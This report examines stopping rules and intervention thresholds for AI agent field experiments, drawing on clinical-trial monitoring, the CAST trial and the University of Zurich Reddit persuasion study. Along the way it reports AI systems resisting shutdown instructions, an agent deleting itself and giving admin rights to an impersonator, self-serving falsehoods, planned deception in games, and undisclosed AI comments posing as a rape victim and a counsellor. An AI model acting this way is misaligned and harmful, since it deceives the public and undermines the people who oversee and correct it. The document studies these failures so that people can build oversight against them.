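# Stopping Rules and Intervention Thresholds for AI Agent Field Experiments

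## What it means to stop an AI agent field experiment

An AI agent field experiment is a study or demonstration in which an AI agent acts in the real world, where it can affect people outside the project. The experimenter, who may be a university group, a company or an individual, gives the agent a goal and some tools, such as an email account or a payment card, and lets it work. A stopping rule, written before the experiment starts, specifies which observations will lead to a pause or an end. Its threshold is the count, rate, amount or kind of event that triggers it.

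Harmful AI systems often go unstopped. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to code about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. That figure is a poor guide to agent field experiments because it also covers deepfakes and biased risk scores. Stops were more likely when the systems were more autonomous.

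### How an agent works through a long run

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems designed to pursue goals, which users often specify in ordinary language, using tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser. The model only produces output. A surrounding program, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the harness, carries out the action specified in that output. The agent gathers context, acts, observes the outcome and repeats the process.

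Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a group of agents that the charity AI Digest has run every weekday since April 2025. At each turn, the model receives a prompt containing a description of its situation and tools, its own memory notes and the latest events. It replies by choosing a tool for an action such as clicking, typing or sending a message. A server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends the model a new prompt. About every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down what to keep, and a new session starts from those notes.

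This matters for stopping because an error in the notes becomes the starting point for later work. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes the model DeepSeek-V3.2 as writing, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." A false belief can last for weeks this way, and a warning from the experimenter can be lost if the agent leaves it out of its notes.

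A run is a continuous period in which an agent operates under one goal and setup. When AI Village's organisers set a new goal, the agents keep their memories, but a new run begins.

An experimenter can discard a bad simulation run and start over, but a run in an open setting can affect outsiders, meaning people or organisations that did not agree to take part. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes sent messages and financial transactions as irreversible, and actions in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, as reversible. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes an experiment between a sealed test and an open one. Its researchers ran agents in software containers, gave them harmless tasks and injected errors, but left them access to real websites. At the prompting of peer reviewers, they later checked the outbound connection records and found no unauthorised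 contact with third parties. An audit after the fact was enough in that case, but if the agents had been emailing strangers, it would have come too late to stop the emails.

An agent that behaves well in a simulation may behave differently outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions.

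### Correction, restriction, pause and end

The mildest response is a correction, a message that tells the agent what to do differently but leaves it all its powers. Binksmith reports sending one to four of these in a typical 20-hour week. Corrections work only if the agent complies. Perez points out that even a firm instruction is just one of the factors that affect what the model does, and cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues. In those experiments, most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message.

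Restriction means removing one of the agent's powers, such as contacting strangers, while the run continues. The experimenter does this through the harness. For example, if the experimenter revokes the password to the email account, the agent cannot send email from it, whatever the model writes. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) separates an agent's action space, which its tools define, from its autonomy, which depends on how people configure the system. Removing a tool shrinks the agent's action space but does not change its goal or autonomy, so experimenters should expect it to keep pursuing that goal with its remaining tools.

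A pause temporarily halts all the agent's actions while people investigate, whereas an end is permanent. A pause calls for a restart condition, which specifies what someone must show before the run may resume.

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* already distinguished halting one category of actions, for instance by revoking financial credentials, from terminating the whole operation. It gave the example of an agent that is scheduling a meeting for five people when somebody switches it off. The agent has sent two invitations, so two people now expect a meeting that may never happen. OpenAI suggested that agents prepare a fallback before they act, such as a script that would notify those two people. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, which operators must do in a set order because cutting the power can cause an accident. A halted agent leaves behind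 scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and each needs closing separately.

An invented example shows how much the choice of response matters. An experimenter gives an agent an email account, a card with $500 on it and the goal of raising money for a food bank through a charity sale on Saturday. On Monday the agent pays $50 towards a hall, with $150 still to pay, and promises tables to 30 stallholders, 12 of whom pay $10 each. The invitation calls the food bank a partner, although the food bank has never replied to the agent. The agent also schedules a reminder to all 30 stallholders for Friday morning. Its outstanding commitments, meaning everything it has promised but not yet delivered or paid for, come to at least $270 ($150 for the hall and $120 for the paid tables). On Wednesday the experimenter learns that the partnership does not exist.

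| Response on Wednesday | What the agent can still do | What remains to be dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Correction: a message tells the agent to retract the claim | Everything | Every promise stands. The agent must send the retraction, and someone must check that it did. |
| Restriction: the experimenter blocks email to outsiders | Plan the sale, pay the hall | The sale goes ahead, but the agent cannot retract anything. The experimenter must write to the stallholders and answer their questions. |
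| Pause | Nothing for now | Friday's reminder goes out unless a person cancels it. The hall's bill falls due. By Sunday there is no sale left to resume. |
| End | Nothing | The experimenter inherits all of it: hold or cancel the sale, settle with the hall, refund the $120 if there is no sale, correct the claim. |

Harsher responses stop new harm faster but leave people with more unfinished work. Pausing the agent is harmless only while its commitments leave room for delay, and ending the experiment requires someone with the time and money to take over.

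Current guidance covers stopping an agent better than cleaning up after it. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely. It leaves deployers to set intervention thresholds, and makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reversing effects where necessary. It lists as future work how to retire an agent safely and the risks to people uninvolved in its operation, both of which a field experiment needs to address.

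### Lies, broken promises and losses

Under the loosest test for a lie, any false statement to an outsider counts. The invitation fails this test because the food bank was not a partner. The test is easy to apply, but a wrong postcode fails it too, and a rule that paused the run for every slip would pause it constantly. Under a narrower test, a false statement counts only if the agent had evidence against it at the time. If the food bank had written back to refuse, and the refusal was in the agent's recent messages or memory notes, the experimenter could establish that from the logs. Whether an outsider relied on the statement is a separate question, which the experimenter can settle only by looking at what the outsider did. If a stallholder paid $10 because the invitation named the food bank, the false statement cost them money, whether or not the agent had ever seen a refusal.

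A decision to stop does not require a finding that the agent intended to deceive. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that, after running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours, the organisation had not noticed any case of an agent stating in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lying. It had seen many self-serving falsehoods where the models apparently should have known better, but it declined to call them lies. A rule that required proof of intent would have stopped none of them. Asking the agent afterwards helps little because, as OpenAI warns, the answer is likely to be made up after the event. When AI Digest did remove a model for similar behaviour, it acted on the effect. According to its review *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, OpenAI's o3 had spent months spreading hallucinated information.

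Research on deception has moved partly in the same direction. *AI Deception* (2025) takes its definition from signalling theory in animal studies, where researchers cannot question their subjects. It counts a system as deceptive when the system creates false beliefs to get outcomes that benefit it. A stopping rule can also drop the requirement that the system benefit, because people outside the experiment are misinformed whether or not it does.

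There is good reason to look for intent to deceive during a pause, and to make the restart condition stricter if it turns up, but not to delay the pause. An agent that plans its deceptions will probably deceive again and may hide it better, whereas someone can fix a bad memory note in a minute. Planned deception does occur, at least in games. *When Agents Lie* describes an experiment in which agents wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 percent of the departures from an announcement were already in the private plan.

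It is useful to distinguish late promises from impossible ones. A late promise has missed its date, but the agent can still keep it. An impossible promise is one the agent cannot keep with its tools, money and remaining time, such as a software agent's offer to greet stallholders at the door in person. A rule about late promises needs a due date and a grace period, while a rule about impossible ones can apply as soon as the agent sends the message. A late promise can also become impossible. For example, a promise to provide a table for Saturday may be late at noon that day and impossible to keep by Sunday. Ending a run can also make every open promise impossible to keep, unless a person takes them over.

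How to treat a loss depends on whose money it is. If the agent wastes the $500 on its card, the experimenter loses money they chose to risk, and a spending cap limits that loss. The stallholders' $120 is different because they agreed to buy tables, not to finance an experiment. Donations the agent holds for the food bank are also other people's money. If the agent takes the $120 and provides no tables, twelve people lose $10 each, but the project's bank balance rises by $120, so their loss would not trigger a threshold on the experimenter's net losses.

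### The experimenter's conflict of interest

There are good reasons to involve someone besides the experimenter in the decision to stop a run, even though the experimenter usually holds the passwords and understands the setup best. Misbehaviour is often the finding that the experiment was set up to produce. Binksmith says the organisers "strongly avoid intervening" because they want to see what agents do on their own, and that they often let agents stray far from a goal to see what happens next. This is sensible research practice, since researchers learn little about autonomy from an agent that people keep rescuing, but the same event that should prompt a pause also makes the run more interesting to watch.

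Experimenters also have a financial reason to keep a run going. AI Village costs on the order of $10,000 a month, and an experimenter who ends a run early has paid for data they will never get. Any harm from continuing falls on outsiders, who have no say in the decision. Perez makes the general point that the party profiting from continued operation may lack an incentive to interrupt it. These incentives can bias even an experimenter acting in good faith who has to decide late at night, with the agent halfway through something remarkable. Clinical trials face similar pressure and commonly refer the question of stopping to a data monitoring committee, an independent group that reviews results as they accumulate.

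### Comparing cases

Four questions make very different experiments comparable: what could have triggered a stop, who had the power to order one, whether the rule existed beforehand, and how long the response took.

A series of small steps can justify stopping an experiment even when no single step would. Perez describes agents that drift across a line this way, with each step looking sensible. A count or running total may therefore catch what a list of forbidden acts misses.

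Authority to stop an agent depends on being able to verify who is giving the order. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's.

Setting a rule in advance only partly protects decisions from the pressures of the moment. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots did so in about 3 percent of such cases. Experimenters therefore need to check separately that a rule exists and that people are willing to apply it.

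Delay includes the time until somebody notices a problem, the time until somebody decides what to do, and the time until the decision takes effect. Noticing may well take the longest, since Binksmith concedes that AI Village's agents produce a great deal that the organisers never notice. In the charity sale, the false invitation goes out on Monday and the experimenter learns of it on Wednesday. If the experimenter pauses the agent on Thursday but forgets the scheduled reminder, the last message goes out on Friday.

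## Clinical trials: monitoring committees and statistical stopping boundaries

Doctors who run a clinical trial have a conflict of interest much like the experimenter's. They are best placed to see the trial going wrong, but they have put years into it and usually hope the treatment works. In 1967, outside advisers to the US National Heart Institute addressed this in what became the Greenberg report, which proposed that a formal committee with members from outside the trial review the results as they came in. According to *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*, the report's call for periodic review also prompted statisticians to work out how to test data repeatedly as they accumulate.

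### How a data monitoring committee works

The main official description of data monitoring committees in the United States is *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The FDA has not finalized its draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), and still lists the 2006 text as final. Both documents are advisory, so trial sponsors may take other approaches.

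The sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) usually appoints the monitoring committee, which can have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, at least one is a statistician, and committees for high-risk trials may also include an ethicist. The FDA advises against appointing anyone with a serious financial stake in the result or strong views about the treatment. It also advises against appointing doctors who are enrolling patients, because knowing the early results might change whom they recruit. It concedes that committees are rarely, if ever, fully independent, since the sponsor generally picks the members, sets their task and pays them.

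The committee works under a written charter. Under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, this sets out the questions the committee will address, the recommendations it can make, when it meets, how many members must attend and who may see which data. Ideally everyone agrees to the charter before the first patient enrols, so that the trial's results cannot influence how the procedures are written.

Committee meetings often have an open and a closed session. The sponsor and the investigators can attend the open session, which covers matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late paperwork, using figures that combine all patients. In the closed session, only the committee members and the statistician who prepared the analysis look at the results for each treatment group. The people running the trial generally do not see this comparison during the trial. If the sponsor saw it and then changed the trial's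 size or its main measure, outsiders would suspect the sponsor of steering towards a result.

People have disagreed about whether the committee should know which group is getting the drug. Some argue that coded labels such as "Group A" and "Group B" keep members objective. The FDA recommends that members have access to the real assignments, because coding can prevent them from weighing a drug's risks against its benefits.

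The committee advises the sponsor, usually to continue the trial unchanged. It can also recommend changing the trial, suspending enrolment or treatment until a doubt is resolved, or ending the trial. Under the FDA's draft, the sponsor makes the final decision on stopping, but the committee should record its reasons in a form that ethics boards and regulators can read, which makes its recommendation awkward for the sponsor to ignore.

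Most trials do not need a committee. The FDA considers one generally unnecessary for early-stage studies and for short studies of symptom relief, unless the patients or the treatment carry unusual risks. It recommends one for controlled trials that compare rates of death or serious illness. US regulations require one only for emergency research that goes ahead without the usual informed consent. A short trial may finish before a committee has met, so the 2006 guidance suggests building in pauses to let the committee review one batch of patients before the next enrols. The 2024 draft adds the option of an independent monitor. An agent field experiment may last only days or weeks, so these arrangements would suit it better than a committee that meets twice a year.

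### Why repeated looks need stricter thresholds

An interim look is a planned examination of the results before a study ends. Each additional look raises the risk of a false positive under the obvious procedure described in the lecture notes *Early Stopping*, which is to analyse the data as they arrive, stop if they show the desired effect, and otherwise continue.

A hypothetical trial has two equal groups, one on a new drug and one on a placebo. It will run until 100 patients have died, with the results checked after every 20 deaths. If the drug does nothing, each death is about as likely to fall in one group as in the other. A simple test divides the difference between the two groups' deaths by the square root of the total number of deaths. If the result exceeds 1.96, the p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least that large less than 5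 percent of the time. At 100 deaths, a split of 60 to 40 just exceeds the threshold, because 20 divided by 10 is 2.

That 5 percent applies to a single test. If the committee applies the same test at all five looks and stops at the first pass, a useless drug will pass in about 14 percent of trials. Five unrelated tests would give about 23 percent. The real figure is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so a trial that looks unremarkable at 80 deaths will probably look unremarkable at 100. The formula in *Early Stopping* gives a correlation of about 0.89 between those two looks.

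Statisticians keep the overall false-positive rate at or near 5 percent by setting a stricter p-value threshold at most or all of the looks. The table shows three common ways to do this in the invented trial. Each cell gives the p-value threshold, followed by the most even split of deaths that would meet it.

| Deaths so far | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
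| 20 | 0.05 (15 to 5) | 0.0158 (16 to 4) | 0.000005 (no split is enough) | 0.001 (18 to 2) |
| 40 | 0.05 (27 to 13) | 0.0158 (28 to 12) | 0.0013 (31 to 9) | 0.001 (31 to 9) |
| 60 | 0.05 (38 to 22) | 0.0158 (40 to 20) | 0.0084 (41 to 19) | 0.001 (43 to 17) |
| 80 | 0.05 (49 to 31) | 0.0158 (51 to 29) | 0.023 (51 to 29) | 0.001 (55 to 25) |
| 100 | 0.05 (60 to 40) | 0.0158 (63 to 37) | 0.041 (61 to 39) | 0.05 (60 to 40) |

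The Pocock boundary uses the same threshold at every look. This makes it the easiest of the three to cross early, but the final threshold is stricter than in a trial with no interim looks. A final split of 62 to 38 would be significant in such a trial but is inconclusive under Pocock.

In this example, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary is a lead of 22 deaths at every look. That lead is impossible to reach after 20 deaths, very hard after 40, and only slightly harder than the ordinary test's threshold after 100. The rule suits people who distrust early results and want the final test to stay close to the ordinary one. Haybittle-Peto is the simplest to explain. It uses a p-value threshold of 0.001 at every look before the last and the usual 0.05 at the last. Its overall false positive rate is slightly above 5 percent.

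The basic Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming methods assume that the committee knows in advance how many looks it will take and when. Real committees have to move meetings and sometimes call extra ones. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, allows for these changes. Before the trial, the statistician specifies how much of the 5 percent false-positive risk the committee may use by the time any given fraction of the expected deaths has occurred. In the simplest version, the share of the risk used equals the fraction of deaths. A first look after a fifth of the expected deaths can use 1 percent, so the result needs a p-value below 0.01. If that look is delayed until a quarter of the deaths have occurred, the threshold rises to 0.0125. Later thresholds take more computation because each look includes data from earlier ones, but the total risk used never exceeds 5 percent.

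A committee could in principle test after every patient, using a method Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s. *Early Stopping* explains that this is impractical for many trials because a patient's result may take months to arrive and the people in charge may be unable to run the analysis each time. An agent's messages can reach a log immediately, so delay is a much smaller obstacle in an agent run.

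### Stopping for benefit, futility and harm

If a new drug is clearly saving lives, it is hard to justify keeping half the patients on a placebo. But if a monitoring committee stops a trial for benefit because of a chance result, a useless drug may go into general use, so committees require strong evidence before they stop.

Stopping for futility means ending a trial because it has little chance of showing what its designers hoped to show. In the invented trial, suppose 30 patients have died in each group. To cross the final O'Brien-Fleming threshold of 61 to 39, the placebo group would need at least 31 of the remaining 40 deaths. Even if the drug really cuts the risk of death by a third, the chance of that, called the conditional power, is under 2 percent. When conditional power is this low, continuing the trial exposes patients to risk for very little gain.

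Harm boundaries are often looser than benefit boundaries, and the FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less rigorous proof of harm. A committee in the invented trial might use O'Brien-Fleming for benefit and Pocock for harm. After 40 deaths, it would need a split of 31 in the control group and 9 in the drug group to declare that the drug works, but 28 in the drug group and 12 in the control group would be enough to act on harm. Waiting for certainty doesn't help patients on an unproven drug that seems to be killing people. However, a committee using a looser boundary will sometimes abandon a good drug because of bad luck.

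The case for acting early is weaker when the treatment is already in wide use. Morain, Carrithers and colleagues (2021), in *Early Stopping in Pragmatic Clinical Trials*, give the example of the Women's Health Initiative, which tested hormone therapy in mostly healthy women after menopause. The therapy was already popular because people believed it prevented heart disease and other conditions. When signs of net harm appeared, the committee waited for very strong evidence because it thought only definitive data would change what doctors did. Morain and colleagues think it might have acted sooner on similar data about a drug that was not yet available. The committee's argument is reasonable when many people outside the trial are taking the drug, but waiting exposed women in the trial to possible harm for longer.

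### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors were giving heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats. Survivors with many extra beats died more often, so suppressing the beats seemed an obvious way to save lives, but no trial had shown that it did. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether it did.

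*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes a plan to enrol 4,400 patients and compare three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) with placebo over three years. The main outcome was sudden death. Before random assignment, every patient tried one or more of the drugs. Only those whose extra heartbeats fell by at least 80 percent entered the main trial, so it was limited to people in whom the drugs appeared to be working.

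The investigators designed the trial to detect a benefit. Its monitoring board met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began, and recommended a stricter test of benefit and a matching boundary for harm. The board used alpha spending, measuring progress as the share of expected sudden deaths that had occurred. The members did not want to be bound by the harm boundary, so they called it advisory. According to DeMets and Friedman, the members did not expect it to play a role.

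The first results came in September 1988, when the trial had 1,147 patients. The tables showed 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on "Drug X" and 19 among 571 on "Drug Y". The board had chosen to work with coded labels and did not ask which group was which. The 22 deaths were only about 5 percent of the expected total, and the trial was meant to study long-term use. The board made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months.

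Drug Y was the active treatment, and 19 to 3 was beyond the harm boundary. The data were also out of date, however, so the miss may be less serious than it looks. Including deaths that clinics had not yet reported, the count was 22 to 10, which would not have crossed the boundary. The result of the simple test used above falls from 3.4 to 2.1. If the board had stopped the trial in September, it would have had to defend the decision as the evidence for it weakened. DeMets and Friedman conclude that a trial needs working data systems from the start. That seems right, because applying a boundary to out-of-date figures can mislead in either direction.

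The centre that handled the data continued to check it monthly, and in late January 1989 it told the institute that the results had become more extreme. The board learned of this in a conference call on March 2, found out which group was which, and asked for more checks, including a search of the clinics for unreported deaths. The board met on April 16 and 17. In the encainide and flecainide comparisons, there had been 33 sudden deaths on the drugs and 9 on placebo. Deaths from any cause numbered 56 on the drugs and 22 on placebo.

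*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) lists 730 patients on the drugs and 725 on placebo. Based on those group sizes, 7.7 percent of the patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months' treatment, compared with 3.0 percent on placebo. The combined results for all three drugs had crossed the harm boundary. The board recommended dropping encainide and flecainide. The sponsor learned of this the same day, and the principal investigators the next day.

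CAST had a stopping rule before it started, an independent group monitoring the results, and a sponsor that acted on the group's advice. Even so, patients kept taking the drugs for about eleven weeks between the January warning and the recommendation, and more than six of those weeks passed between the conference call and the meeting.

DeMets and Friedman say that waiting for a quarter or half of the expected deaths would have harmed patients unnecessarily. The revised plan expected 300 sudden deaths. As a rough projection, if the trial had continued until 150, with the same ratio between the groups as up to April, about 118 would have been on the drugs and 32 on placebo. That is an excess of 86, compared with 24 when the board acted. The final count of deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia was less uneven, at 43 to 16, and that ratio would give an excess of about 69.

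The drugs could have done more harm outside the trial than in it. Maloney reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of the two drugs. Some of them had other heart conditions, so CAST's death rates do not apply to all of them. But among 1,000 patients like those in the trial, the difference in death rates amounts to about 46 extra deaths in ten months.

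A committee that watched only the other measurements would have let the trial continue. The trial's final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991), found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks or several other nonlethal problems. The drugs had also suppressed the extra beats, as intended.

The board kept the moricizine part going because few patients had taken the drug and the results slightly favoured it. It also recommended a redesign, in which some patients took a placebo during a two-week run-in. In the first phase, every patient in the run-in had taken an active drug, so nobody could tell whether starting treatment was itself dangerous. By April 1991 there had been 12 sudden deaths on moricizine in the run-in and 3 on placebo. The difference had not crossed the boundary, and the board voted to continue and meet again in three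 months. In July the deaths numbered 15 and 3, the chance of showing a benefit in the main trial had dropped below 10 percent, and the board recommended stopping.

### Inflated results from early stopping

The main objection to early stopping is that it tends to exaggerate a treatment's effect. Among trials of the same drug, those that cross a benefit boundary early tend to be those where chance made the drug look more effective than it is.

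In the invented trial, suppose the drug cuts the risk of death by a third, so that deaths tend to split 60 to 40 between the control and drug groups. Under Pocock's boundary, the trial can stop for benefit at the first look only if the split is at least 16 to 4. About one such trial in 20 would get that result. Those trials would correctly find that the drug works, but they would all estimate that it cuts deaths by 75 percent or more, which is more than twice the true reduction.

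Real trials seem to show the same pattern. In 2010 Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same questions that had not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials found that a treatment reduced deaths by 20 percent, the stopped trials would typically have found a reduction of about 43 percent. Large gaps were most common when the stopped trial had recorded few events.

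CAST also shows how unstable early figures are, although late reporting explains the sharpest change. In September 1988 the ratio of sudden deaths on the drugs to those on placebo was above 6, but it fell to about 2 when the late reports were added. It was nearly 4 the following April and under 3 in the final count. Moricizine went from looking slightly helpful to looking dangerous.

This objection has good replies. Part of the gap that Bassler and colleagues found arises because the trials that ran to the end include those in which chance made the treatment look less effective than it was. The exaggeration also shrinks if the committee waits longer. Under O'Brien-Fleming, a trial that just crosses the boundary after 80 deaths shows a reduction of 43 percent, which is much closer to the true 33 percent. And a decision to stop does not require a precise estimate. The CAST board needed to know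 whether the drugs were killing more people than placebo, and the answer was yes whether the ratio was 2 or 4.

The objection is strongest when a trial stops for benefit after few events and doctors then use the estimate to choose treatments. It is a weak reason to delay stopping for harm. An experimenter who pauses an agent after a burst of false messages should still not report the rate during that burst as the agent's usual rate.

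### Judgement, and trials in ordinary care

A committee usually recommends stopping when the results cross a benefit boundary, but the FDA does not require it to. The boundary does not account for side effects, and a worrying one may appear just as the results cross it. If a committee stops for benefit before the results reach the boundary, however, the 5 percent guarantee no longer holds, and the FDA warns that the results may be difficult to interpret. Committees have more freedom to stop early for harm, because doing so does not create a false claim that the drug works.

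Judgement about when to stop a trial works better when people have settled the hard questions beforehand. In *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) criticise trial protocols for often leaving stopping guidelines vague or omitting them. They want investigators and statisticians to decide in advance how to weigh benefits against hazards, how small a benefit would still matter to patients, and whether stopping for harm should require less evidence than stopping for benefit. Discretion is also safer with a committee whose members gain nothing from continuing the trial. An experimenter who runs an agent alone and reserves the right to overrule a threshold lacks that protection.

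Pragmatic trials, which test treatments in ordinary medical care, are the medical trials most similar to field experiments, and committees find them harder to monitor than other trials. Many rely on health records, which rarely reach the committee in real time. Morain and colleagues note that this can make interim safety checks difficult or impossible. Also, if study staff regularly speak to the treated patients but know the comparison group only from its records, they will hear about more health problems in the treated group even when the treatment is harmless. An experimenter who learns of an agent's mistakes mainly from complaints has a similar problem, because the number of complaints depends partly on how easy it is to complain.

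Clinics in pragmatic trials also deliver treatments differently, so when two groups do equally well, the committee may not be able to tell whether the treatment failed or the clinics never delivered it properly. Futility also has a different meaning in these trials. Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues, in *Decisions About Early Termination*, see no ethical concern about continuing a comparison of two common treatments that look equally good. A firm finding that they are equal would help patients choose on other grounds, such as cost or convenience.

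### What an agent run lacks

CAST counted sudden deaths, a measure of harm that everyone accepted. When outcomes are harder to classify, a trial can appoint a separate committee to judge each case without knowing which treatment the patient received. Agent runs usually have no agreed measure. The charity sale's invitation counts as a lie on one test and an honest mistake on another, so an experimenter can change the number of lies recorded by changing the definition. The figures that are easiest to record, such as money raised or tasks finished, may improve while something more serious goes wrong, as in CAST, where extra heartbeats decreased but deaths rose.

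Most runs also lack a control group. Some stallholders would lose $10 at a sale badly organised by a person, so without a comparison nobody can say whether the agent did worse. Some events need no comparison. The FDA distinguishes harms that can be attributed to a drug from a single case, such as a sudden collapse in white blood cells, from harms such as heart attacks, which older patients suffer anyway. A false email can similarly be attributed to the agent from a single case, because the log shows that the agent sent it. Poor sales would be harder to attribute, since rain could also explain them. Medical guidance offers little on studies without controls. RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes* reports that AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, complained that the 2024 draft does not seem to cover them.

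Statistical boundaries also assume many participants whose results are largely separate. CAST had recruited 2,309 patients by the end of March 1989, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989), whereas a run may involve a single agent. If that agent copies one false belief from its memory notes into 50 emails, the 50 false statements come from one error. Counting them separately, as a trial counts deaths, would greatly overstate the evidence about how often the agent gets things wrong. A rule about harm to outsiders can still reasonably count all 50, because doing so would not overstate the number of people misled.

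The last difference is consent. Patients in most trials agree to take part, and if new risks appear, a committee can recommend telling them and asking for their consent again. That agreement helps to justify exposing them to some risk while the evidence builds up. Outsiders affected by an agent run have not consented, may not know that an experiment is happening, and cannot withdraw from it. This makes it much harder to justify letting harm continue until the evidence is statistically convincing. US drug regulations treat missing consent as a reason for more oversight, and they require a monitoring committee only for emergency research done without consent.

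## The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment: ethics review without monitoring

In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began testing, without the participants' consent, whether AI-written arguments could change minds in ordinary online debate. They ran the experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers did not tell the members or moderators about the experiment.

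### Design and human review

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software randomly assigned each suitable new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the researchers' accounts posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

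According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the researchers started with 34 accounts, but 21 were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else on the forum. The other 13 continued, apparently posting 10 to 15 comments a day between them, for a total of about four months. Counts of the comments range from 1,532 in the public archive to 1,783 in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

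Many of the comments claimed an invented identity. CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, the moderators' announcement to members, listed accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the archived comments and found that 657, or 43 percent, claimed a personal identity such as a profession, a nationality or an experience. They checked a sample of 100 classifications and found no systematic errors.

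The researchers told the moderators that they had manually reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful. Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications* quotes a passage from their plan that allowed this review to take place "before or shortly after" publication, so a harmful comment could have been live before anyone read it. Reading every comment beforehand would have taken roughly a quarter of an hour a day, since the median comment was 226 words long and 15 comments a day come to about 3,400 words.

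Under the same plan, the reviewer would delete a comment that was ethically problematic or that mentioned being AI-generated. This rule applied only to single comments, with no number of deletions at which the researchers would pause the study, and it treated honest disclosure as a fault. The AI still impersonated a rape survivor, so either the review failed or the researchers considered this acceptable. They had also weakened another possible safeguard by falsely telling the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, according to instructions published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

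### What the ethics committee advised

A faculty ethics committee reviewed the study in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. The committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

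The researchers said the university approved the study. A university spokeswoman said that the ethics committee's opinions are recommendations with no legal force, and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. Binding ethics review under Switzerland's Human Research Act covers research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body, which excludes a study of persuasion.

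The researchers broke the forum's rule on AI comments and later apologised. They informed nobody until they had finished collecting data. The committee may not have known exactly what it was reviewing. According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers had cited a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before settling the details of each study.

The moderators also said that the committee had authorised "values based arguments", and that the researchers switched during the experiment to personalised arguments and a specially trained model without consulting the committee. The researchers may have made this change before they posted anything, because the plan that Munger quotes already contains the instructions for profiling users. But if the moderators are right that the committee never saw the change, it advised on a milder study than the one the researchers ran.

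Nobody outside the team seems to have been required to look for harm while the experiment ran. The university has described a review beforehand and an investigation afterwards, but no reports, visits or outside monitor in between. This is like a clinical trial that has ethics approval but no data monitoring committee.

### Missed reasons to pause

The clearest warning came in the first two weeks, when the platform hid 21 of the 34 accounts. The committee had told the researchers to comply with the platform's rules, but they continued with the remaining accounts. A stopping rule could have required them to pause when the platform hid the first account and to resume only with the committee's agreement.

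The experiment would also have crossed a threshold on false statements almost immediately. If the invented identities were spread evenly over the experiment, the accounts posted four to six a day. Applying the threshold would not have required establishing what the models intended, because any claim by a language model to be a trauma counsellor is false.

Complaints would not have worked as a trigger for intervention. The researchers' draft reports that users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated, and presents this as a finding about how well such accounts blend in. But users who did not suspect an experiment could not complain about it, however much harm it was doing.

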